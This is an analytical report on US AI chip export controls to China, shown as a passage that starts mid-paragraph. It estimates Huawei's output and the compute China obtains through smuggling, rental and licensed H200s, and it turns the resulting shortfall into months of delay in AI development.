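The Shenzhen price of $4,000 for a 24-gigabyte stack, or about $167 per gigabyte, also casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI calls speculative. Two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied smugglers had unusual revenue, which Epoch AI divided by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At $167 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent only about one-eleventh as much memory. However, the distributors may have charged much less than the Shenzhen price, since brokers and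 couriers also take a share.

### Converting chips into useful work

Huawei's chips rank differently on arithmetic speed, which H100e measures, than on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.21 |
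| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Huawei's 2026 chip does fewer calculations per second than its 2025 chip. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire takes this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make high-performance chips. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei gave up speed per chip to get more working chips from each wafer. Huawei cut the area of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

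Software reduces the useful speed further. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, which Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much newer, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often complain of crashes and poor documentation. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance.

Blablová and Rahman apply that 60% to the H100's theoretical maximum of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 593 trillion for the 910C, or about 79% of its own maximum. But they also cite tests in which H100s reached only 700 to 750 trillion. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' measured speeds, which is the more natural reading, the 910C managed about 420 to 450 trillion. Each 910C would then count as 0.6 of an H100 instead of 0.77, and ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs would provide 390,000 H100e of useful work rather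 than 499,000.

The evidence on the Ascend 950 is more favourable for serving users. According to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*, a Morgan Stanley report found that the Ascend 950 and a chip from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, produced text 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Based on arithmetic speed alone, the 950 should be about 3.4 times as fast. The H20's fast memory probably explains much of the difference.

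Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips on one fast network, and Huawei plans to link 8,192 Ascend 950s in a larger system. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Epoch AI notes that data passing between distant chips in the larger Huawei system will share connections that may become congested. The design suits some models better than others, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge it.

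In China, a chip's energy efficiency matters less than its speed. Blablová and Rahman list the same 700-watt rating for the 910C and the H100, so the 910C does about three-quarters as much arithmetic per watt as the H100. It does about half as much per watt as the B200. This lower efficiency raises costs, but McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in electricity generation, so a power shortage is unlikely to leave many Ascend chips idle.

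### Training models and serving users

To serve a user, a chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which mostly requires arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, for the first stage and the 950DT for work that needs more memory bandwidth. Software problems do more damage in training, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

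This helps explain why Chinese companies have used Ascends mostly to serve users. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for serving and keep their Nvidia chips for training. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's forecast for the year, and had no current plans to train on them.

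Chinese companies have trained some models on domestic chips. In January 2024, iFLYTEK released a language model reportedly trained on them. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* aims to test that claim against technical papers and supply data. Domestic chips can therefore replace some training capacity, but a company that can get Nvidia chips still has good reason to prefer them.

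An estimate should give separate totals for serving and training. For serving, an analyst can multiply the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast by their memory bandwidth, which gives the equivalent of about 1.17 million H100s. For training, the analyst might leave out the 950PR, since Huawei did not design it for that purpose, and reduce the remaining 492,000 H100 equivalents by about a fifth, in line with DeepSeek's test. That leaves roughly 380,000, or about a third of the serving total. This assumes that the 950DT loses as much speed to software as the 910C did, which nobody has shown publicly.

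### Market share and volume

Morgan Stanley projected that Huawei would take 62% of China's AI chip market in 2026, with Cambricon second at 14%, while Nvidia's share has fallen to almost nothing (The Next Web). These figures are compatible with a severe shortage. Suppose buyers get 900 chips from abroad and 100 from domestic factories. If a ban stops all imports and domestic output rises to 150, domestic companies have 100% of the market, but buyers have lost 85% of their supply.

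Huawei's total output, however, is far smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 is less than 4% of Nvidia's total. McGuire had earlier estimated, with assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei, that it would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected the percentage to fall because Nvidia's chips were improving faster.

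Calculating an offset rate requires an estimate of what China would have bought, which neither percentage includes. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue from China before the controls. If Chinese buyers would have taken 20% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and the cap allowed them none, the cut would be 4.6 million H100e. Huawei's entire output would offset 19% of that cut, and the part that probably uses Chinese memory would offset 11%. If Huawei would have made 200,000 H100e of that part anyway, the 11% falls to 6.5%. These percentages are upper limits on Huawei's contribution only if the 20% baseline is not too high. It might be too high, for example because Beijing itself limits Nvidia purchases.

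Satellite images show the same gap at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. In a comparison published that month, Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a larger site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips, or roughly 11% of Colossus 2.

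A site with 7% of the largest data centre's capacity can still train a powerful model. Horinger would need about 24 days at 30% of its rated speed, or 48 days at 15%, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. Huawei's software is a bigger obstacle than the number of chips, because it may not be able to keep that many working together.

### What the controls added to China's own policy

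China's government was already trying to build a domestic chip industry before the export controls, which some critics say created the industry they were supposed to hold back. It began its most ambitious chip programme in 2014 and has since put in an estimated $150 billion of public money. In a 2017 national plan, it identified hardware as a weak point in Chinese AI. It also set a target for domestic chips to meet 70% of the country's demand by 2025. They met only about 30% that year, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

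CSIS claims only that the controls accelerated this effort by changing what customers wanted. Chinese companies had long resisted official pressure to buy domestic chips because foreign ones were better. Once they risked losing their foreign suppliers, they had reason to buy Chinese chips as insurance, and Chinese manufacturers gained customers willing to test and use their products.

The best figures on domestic replacement are for chipmaking equipment. Domestic companies had about 10% to 15% of the Chinese market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. But some of that growth might have happened anyway. If the share would have risen from 15% to 20% without the controls, the controls account for 15 of the 20 percentage points gained, but only 7 if it would have reached 28%. CSIS says domestic equipment had made little headway by 2021 despite years of state funding, which supports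 a larger effect from the controls. It also says the recent gains probably reflect equipment for older types of chips, so they reveal little about AI chips.

Restricting Nvidia's sales creates demand for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but restricting memory and lithography machines makes Ascends harder to build. The second effect was probably stronger in 2026. Patel and colleagues' forecast implies that Huawei could have assembled more than 15 times as many 910Cs if memory had been plentiful. That is a comparison of production capacity, and Huawei might not have found buyers for 5 million chips if customers could also have bought from Nvidia. But Popa reports that Huawei and other Chinese designers raised prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, which suggests that they were short of parts rather than customers.

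The long-run argument is that demand for domestic chips eventually increases their supply. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, which can pay for research and factories. Chinese developers who have to use Ascends also find faults in CANN that Huawei can then fix. CSIS concludes that any advantage from the controls may be short-lived, citing reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a type of machine that SMIC cannot import.

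Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and would continue without them. In their view, selling Nvidia chips to China would only help its AI companies through the shortage until domestic factories caught up. Their argument is persuasive about the government's intentions but less so about private customers, who bought few advanced Chinese chips while they could still get better foreign ones.

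Epoch AI replies that even rapid growth would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. It expects no useful output from Chinese lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to work around this by stacking processor dies, which relies partly on equipment the US rules do not cover. However, the first Ascend to use this method is not due until 2030. In an optimistic scenario, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

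The same scenario looks less reassuring in absolute terms, because 12 to 18 million H100e is between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output. If a dangerous use of AI requires a fixed amount of computing power rather than parity with the United States, Huawei could supply that amount long before it catches up with Nvidia.

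## Estimating how demand moves when a route opens or closes

When a government closes one route around a cap, some buyers move to the others. The switching share is the part of the closed route's volume that reappears on other routes:

Net cut = volume on the closed route × (1 − switching share)

Suppose Chinese companies rent 700,000 H100e abroad, slightly more than King's lower bound, and a new rule ends all of these rentals. They lose 560,000 H100e if they replace 20% of the lost compute elsewhere, but only 280,000 if they replace 60%.

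Analysts can also use the switching share to estimate how closing a route changes the offset rate. In the earlier example, buyers recovered 500 of the 800 chips that the cap cut, including 250 through rental. If a rule ends rental and 40% of that volume moves to other routes, buyers lose 150 chips and the offset rate falls from 62.5% to about 44%.

### What determines the switching share

Buyers can switch only as far as other routes have spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. To replace 60% of 700,000 rented H100e within a year, they would have to bring in another 420,000, almost doubling their volume. Huawei can't fill the gap quickly either while it is short of memory.

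The share also depends on how long buyers have had to adjust, so any estimate of it needs a date. A rental ban removes a stock of working chips at once, while smugglers and factories add new ones month by month. If other routes supply an extra 140,000 H100e a year, the switching share is 20% after one year and 60% after three.

Price determines which renters switch to buying. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, puts the median cloud price of an H200 at about $4 an hour at the end of 2025. At that price, renting eight for a year costs about $280,000, so the server costs about as much as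 three years of rental. A company that needs chips continuously might pay that, but a start-up planning one two-month training run probably wouldn't.

Legal risk matters most to large companies. ByteDance, with its large foreign business, has more to lose from buying smuggled chips than a small company that operates only in China. Since large companies hold most of the known rental contracts, much of their demand would probably move to lawful substitutes or disappear. Buyers may also wait if they expect the government to reverse the rule.

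### The end of A800 and H800 sales in 2023

Rule changes offer natural experiments. An analyst can compare the other routes before and after a closure, and estimate the switching share as follows:

Switching share = increase on other routes caused by the closure ÷ volume lost on the closed route

The difficult words are "caused by", because volumes on other routes also change for other reasons.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the A800 and H800, Nvidia's modified chips for China. ChinaTalk counts about 400,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of legal sales to China since October 2022. Subtracting 224,000 H100e of H20s leaves at most 176,000 for the A800 and H800. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 159,000 H100e into China in 2024.

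Dividing 159,000 by 176,000 gives 90%, but that is not a reliable estimate of the share of demand that switched to smuggled chips. Some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, because the H100 and A100 had been restricted since 2022. The yearly estimates from CNAS and Epoch AI start only in 2024, so they provide no earlier baseline. Some former A800 and H800 buyers took H20s instead, and others had stocked up in advance. The episode is consistent with substantial switching to smuggled chips, but the amount can't be determined from it.

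### The H20 ban of 2025

The H20 ban was shorter and had clearer dates. It began in April 2025, and the US government reversed it in July. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in roughly that period. Nvidia had reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in late April, so the smuggled chips were worth about 22% of a quarter's lost sales.

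The ratio is very different when measured in computing power. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.5 million H20s, spread evenly over the 17 months between November 2023 and April 2025, comes to about 265,000 chips every three months. That is only 40,000 H100e because the H20 computes so slowly. The smuggled chips come to about 40,000 H100e at $25,000 each, or 56,000 at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case.

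| Measure | H20 sales in three months | Smuggled during the ban | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $4.6 billion | $1 billion | 22% |
| Arithmetic speed | 40,000 H100e | 40,000–56,000 H100e | 100%–140% |
| Inference, counting each H20 as one H100 | 265,000 | 40,000–56,000 | 15%–21% |

Smugglers may therefore have replaced all the training capacity that the ban removed, but only a small part of the inference capacity.

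These ratios treat every smuggled chip as a response to the ban, so they are upper bounds on switching for the volume that the Financial Times found. An analyst should first subtract the smuggling that would have happened anyway. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, which averages 40,000 H100e a quarter, leaves between zero and 16,000 H100e and lowers the ratio for arithmetic speed to between zero and 40%. Buyers had probably also placed some orders before the ban began, including for some of the Supermicro servers that allegedly arrived in April and May.

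The Financial Times could count only the sales it found, however, so total smuggling was probably larger. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 averages 120,000 H100e a quarter, 80,000 more than in 2024 and twice the arithmetic capacity of the lost H20 sales. Switching alone cannot produce a share of 200%, so much of the growth must have had other causes, such as the arrival of Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips and rising demand for AI.

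Buyers did not come back when the route reopened. H20 sales were only about $50 million between August and October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. That was about 1% of H20 sales in the quarter before the ban, and less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in total revenue that Nvidia announced on the call (Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)). The summary attributes the missing orders to geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China. An analyst therefore can't assume that reopening a route reverses the effect of closing it.

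### H200 licences and Beijing's restrictions

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for a much better chip by making H200 licences possible. The rule limited exports to half the volume the seller shipped to customers in the United States. IFP estimated that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million.

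Few of those chips arrived. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, reports that Chinese customs officers were told in January to block H200s, and that by April Nvidia had no revenue from H200 sales to China. In July a senior US export control official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing then let in some chips, and by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

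Nvidia's revenue provides the best estimate of total sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its August forecast had assumed no revenue from AI chips in China (Nvidia). $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s at the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports, or about 71,000 at $34,000, the top of the US price range. The number would be lower still if the revenue included other server parts. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more, so the total sold by early December 2026 was probably still around 90,000.

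| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Exports allowed by the US volume limit | 787,000 to 1 million |
| Stored in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia, estimated from revenue | About 90,000 |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

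The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at $27,000 each, nearly seven times the revenue Nvidia reported. Most of them therefore cannot be included in that quarter's reported sales, and adding them to the 90,000 would overstate how many chips Chinese companies had obtained.

Conflicting rules may explain why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong. According to Jordamøn, the United States required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export rules but has separate customs from the mainland. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them, according to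 Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

US permission did not restore sales. Beijing, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, had in effect imposed a second cap. But demand persisted, and the price of an H200 server on China's unofficial market roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. Measuring Chinese demand by licensed sales would therefore greatly underestimate it.

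Opening a route adds less computing power than its sales suggest if buyers use the new chips in place of others. If 60% of the 90,000 H200s replaced chips that companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented, the net gain was 36,000. The rising unofficial price is not evidence that licensed sales had much effect on smuggling.

The H200's absence also pushed demand towards weaker chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If the card needs no licence, its TPP must be below 4,800, or about 0.3 H100e, so 3 million cards would provide at most about 910,000 H100e. That maximum is higher than King's lower bound for all rented chips. However, some of the cards may never arrive, and many small chips are harder to use together for training than a few powerful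 ones.

### The November 2026 rule

The US government restricted the rental of computing power on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The limit equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. At 30% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take seven years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights.

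Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator also needs a licence if it buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators that don't need more American chips have less to fear from that threat, and so less reason to give up a Chinese customer. An exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, could matter to ByteDance.

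The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale, but they still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the 12 million TPP limit.

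The new country licences should lower the switching share because they affect smuggling as well as rental. A broker in Malaysia will find it harder to buy chips for either purpose. But the chips already in the region will remain there, and an operator that loses its Chinese customers may be tempted to sell its hardware to smugglers.

### Which routes could absorb the demand

The H200s in Hong Kong are the largest visible reserve. If Beijing let all 600,000 into the mainland, they could replace 86% of 700,000 rented H100e. Beijing's reported limit of fewer than 200,000 would allow about 110,000 more than have already been sold, and Nvidia would also have to resume shipments.

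Renters could also switch to Chinese chips. An industry source told The Nation Thailand that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might do so (*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026). Bulk orders had already raised the price of Ascend chips by about 20% in spring 2026, according to Jordamøn, so extra demand may raise prices more than output.

Some rental could continue at separate data centres that are each below the limit. Providing 700,000 H100e this way would take more than 900 data centres, but 130 could provide almost 100,000 H100e for inference and small training jobs. Data centres inside the United States may also remain available for rental, because the rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

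The following scenarios show what it would take to reach a switching share of 20% or 60% within a year.

| Route | H100e at 20% | H100e at 60% | Assumption behind the 60% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 50,000 | 120,000 | 25% more than in 2025 |
| Licensed H200s | 20,000 | 110,000 | Beijing approves almost 200,000 in total |
| Domestic chips | 30,000 | 90,000 | 10% more than Huawei's forecast output for 2026 |
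| Small or US-based rentals | 40,000 | 100,000 | About 130 small sites, or fewer with US capacity |
| Total | 140,000 | 420,000 | |

These numbers are illustrative. They leave out the RTX Pro 5500 because companies ordered those cards before the rule, and only additional orders would count as switching. Reaching 60% without those cards would require all four routes to expand substantially at once, so a share closer to 20% seems more likely in the first year. The share for training would probably be lower, since domestic chips and small rentals suit inference better.

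### What data would show switching

Several measurements taken before the rule can serve as starting points.

| Route | Measurement | Level before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server in China | More than 6 million yuan |
| Smuggling | Unofficial price of a Blackwell server in China | More than 20 million yuan |
| Smuggling | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records | $3.2 billion over 2024 and 2025 |
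| Licensed chips | Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October |
| Domestic chips | Huawei's output | 880,000 H100e forecast for 2026 |
| Rental | Capacity of the DayOne campus in Johor | 584,000 H100e in October |

Prices and quantities are most useful together. If unofficial prices rise while the trade gap stays the same, renters are probably trying to buy smuggled chips that smugglers cannot supply. If both rise, more of the demand has moved to smuggling. Rents in Johor should also fall relative to US rents if Chinese customers leave and nobody replaces them.

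The unofficial price of more than 6 million yuan is an offer, not a completed sale. It works out at about 750,000 yuan per chip, although the server also contains other parts. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement notice from 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. An analyst should compare the same product and type of sale over time, since switching between these two series could look like a large shift in demand.

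Even good data may not isolate the rule's effect. Nvidia announced that it had stopped licensed H200 sales the day after the US government announced the rule, and it also suspended shipments to partners in South-East Asia in late 2026. Any of these changes could raise smuggling prices. The rule's future is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule appeared as President Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping, and that he often threatens technology measures before such meetings. Renters who expect a deal may delay switching.

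Data from before the 17 February deadline will be of little use, because existing services can continue until then. Chupilkin and colleagues found that new trade routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions on Russia. With a similar delay here, the first useful evidence would appear between April and June 2027. Moonshot's warning of slower model releases suggests that at least one renter did not expect to replace all its foreign computing power.

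### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule controls rental indirectly, through the export of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that BIS has said in advisory opinions since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services.

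*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, says the bill would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, which could include a company in Shanghai using chips in Texas. The bill would not restrict anyone by itself, because BIS would first have to write rules on which chips, customers and uses to cover.

The House of Representatives passed its version in January 2026. The Senate's narrower version covers only customers who rent basic computing infrastructure. IAPS points out that a company could avoid it by training the same model on a managed platform, where the cloud provider runs more of the software, and recommends covering those services too. The House version appears to cover even finished software used over the internet, which could give BIS power over access to American AI models as well as chips.

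The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by early December 2026. Freshfields had suggested in July that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export control measures in the defence bill. It was unclear whether the final text would include the Act.

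## Adding up the routes and converting the total into delay

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 2.5 million H100e through legal purchases, domestic factories, smuggling and foreign rental. An analyst can compare that total with a baseline and convert the shortfall into months of delay.

### China's total at the end of 2025

Chips that China bought legally or made itself total about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI implies this figure when it describes almost 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling as roughly a quarter of that total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) supports a similar number. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI also equates its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e with roughly 3% of the world total, which implies a world total of about 22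 million H100e. Five percent of that is 1.1 million.

The table adds smuggling and rental, using King's lower bound for rental in the middle column, and compares the result with ChinaTalk's count.

| Route | Epoch AI and King (H100e) | ChinaTalk (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 1,200,000 | 1,364,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 | 1,026,000 |
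| Total | 2,530,000 | 2,842,000 |

Without rental, the two totals are almost identical, at about 1.86 and 1.82 million H100e. Most of the difference therefore comes from rental, for which the middle column uses a lower bound and ChinaTalk uses a median. The rental figures also date from spring 2026 and may include capacity that was not yet running at the end of 2025.

The figures in the first row probably differ slightly because ChinaTalk counted about 203,000 H100e from Chinese designers other than Huawei, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, whereas Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch AI's ownership data. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be 1.16 million.

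Customs records give a rough check on the chips inside China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data, puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18% by number but only about 10% by computing power. The 1.86 million H100e in the table would be 8.5% of the world's AI computing power. The two shares in the report imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

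ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for its total. These endpoints equal the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its four ranges. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were too low or all four were too high. If their errors were independent, the range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

### Checking the total against China's workload

ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do, wherever the chips are, so in principle it includes rented chips too. It also came to 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing.

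The second analyst estimated that serving users kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Businesses that build AI into their own software accounted for about 50,000 of these, the largest category, while some 300 million casual users needed only about 1,000. Chips that serve users are not always busy, so the analyst divided 237,000 by an assumed utilisation of 55% to get 431,000 installed chips. Training added 128,000. The analyst then divided the sum by 20%, the assumed share of China's chips in use at any moment, to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or waiting between training runs.

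This method counts idle time twice. If 20% of all chips are working at a given moment, the total is the number of working chips divided by 0.2, but this method divides a number that already includes the idle chips added in the 55% step. Serving uses 237,000 working chips. Training uses an average of about 34,000 over the year, because ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters run for only four months, at 80% utilisation. The corrected total is 271,000 ÷ 0.2, or about 1.4 million H100e.

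The assumption that 20% of chips are working at any moment matters even more. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives corrected totals of 2.7 million at 10% and 0.9 million at 30%. A total of 2.5 million would mean that only about 11% of China's chips were working at any moment. That is possible, given the idle data centres that Chinese journalists have described, but it means the demand estimate provides little support for the supply estimate.

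### The offset rate under two assumed baselines

The next table measures the offset against two illustrative baselines, 15% and 25% of a world total of 22 million H100e. It assumes that extra Chinese purchases would have left fewer chips for other buyers without changing the world total, because chip production was limited.

| Millions of H100e | 15% baseline | 25% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.3 | 5.5 |
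| Gap left by legal and domestic chips | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Smuggled and rented chips | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Share of the gap filled | 63% | 31% |
| Fall in total access | 23% | 54% |

The shares of 63% and 31% understate the full offset rate because they are based on the assumption that China would have made every domestic chip anyway. Subtracting ChinaTalk's 460,000 H100e of legal imports from 1.2 million leaves about 740,000 domestic H100e. If half of those exist only because of the controls, the offset rate rises to 69% with the lower baseline and 36% with the higher one. If all of them do, it rises to 73% and 41%.

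Rental that would have happened anyway has the opposite effect. If it makes up 40% of all rental, smuggled chips and the other rented chips together fill 58% or 26% of the remaining gap.

The uncertainty about smuggling makes a larger difference. Across Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, the share of the gap filled runs from 46% to 108% with the lower baseline and from 22% to 53% with the higher one. A share above 100% would mean that Chinese companies ended up with more than 3.3 million H100e, and that the lower baseline, 15% of the world total, is probably too low.

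One way to choose between the baselines is to use Nvidia's sales before the controls, when, by McGuire's account, it earned 20% to 25% of its revenue from China. That share cannot apply to the whole world total, because about 4 million H100e of the total are chips that Google designed and Epoch AI counts as Google's own. Applying it to the other 18 million gives 3.6 to 4.5 million H100e, or 16% to 20% of the world total. Smuggling and rental would then fill between 40% and 55% of the gap. This estimate is still crude, since the 18 million also includes chips from Amazon and Huawei.

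Chinese companies might not have maintained that share of purchases as the cost of competing rose. Brookings, a US think tank, attributes their shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Both gaps support the lower baseline, but the controls partly caused them, because a company that can't get enough chips earns less from AI and finds it harder to raise money.

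### What China added in 2026

China's computing power kept growing in 2026, but probably more slowly than the world's.

| Source | H100e added in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | Epoch AI's forecast |
| Smuggling | 480,000 | Assumes the same volume as in 2025 |
| Licensed H200s | 90,000 | Nvidia's reported revenue |
| Total | 1,450,000 | |

These additions would bring the total to about 4 million H100e, if rental stayed constant. The table leaves out smaller Chinese designers and the weaker Nvidia cards that Chinese companies ordered in the autumn. The smuggling figure could be too high, because Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow.

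*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total computing power grew at the same rate, it reached 55 million H100e by the end of 2026, and China's share fell from almost 12% to about 7%. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives a faster rate for the total, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would put China's share below 6%. 何 reports that the United States received 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026.

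Demand in China may have grown faster than supply. ChinaTalk calculated that China would need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if the work of serving users doubled, 11 million if it grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold. The amount of text that AI models process worldwide grows roughly fivefold a year. Removing the double-counted idle time cuts the three figures to about 2.5, 6 and 12 million. China's 4 million H100e would cover a doubling, but could cover fivefold growth only if companies used more of their idle chips.

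### Converting a shortage into months

Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same hardware, so a company with fewer chips can eventually match what another company did with more. The wait depends on the size of the shortage and the speed of this progress:

Delay in years = ln(baseline compute ÷ compute obtained) ÷ ln(yearly gain in what a unit of compute achieves)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a unit of compute achieves three times as much each year, a company with a third of the baseline compute is one year behind and a company with a ninth is two years behind, so doubling the shortage does not double the delay.

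The table below applies the formula to China, first with this threefold gain and then with a sixfold one.

| Case | Delay with a threefold gain | Delay with a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15% baseline, legal and domestic chips only | 11.0 months | 6.8 months |
| 15% baseline, all routes | 2.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 25% baseline, legal and domestic chips only | 16.6 months | 10.2 months |
| 25% baseline, all routes | 8.5 months | 5.2 months |
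| Delay removed by smuggling and rental | 8.1 months | 5.0 months |

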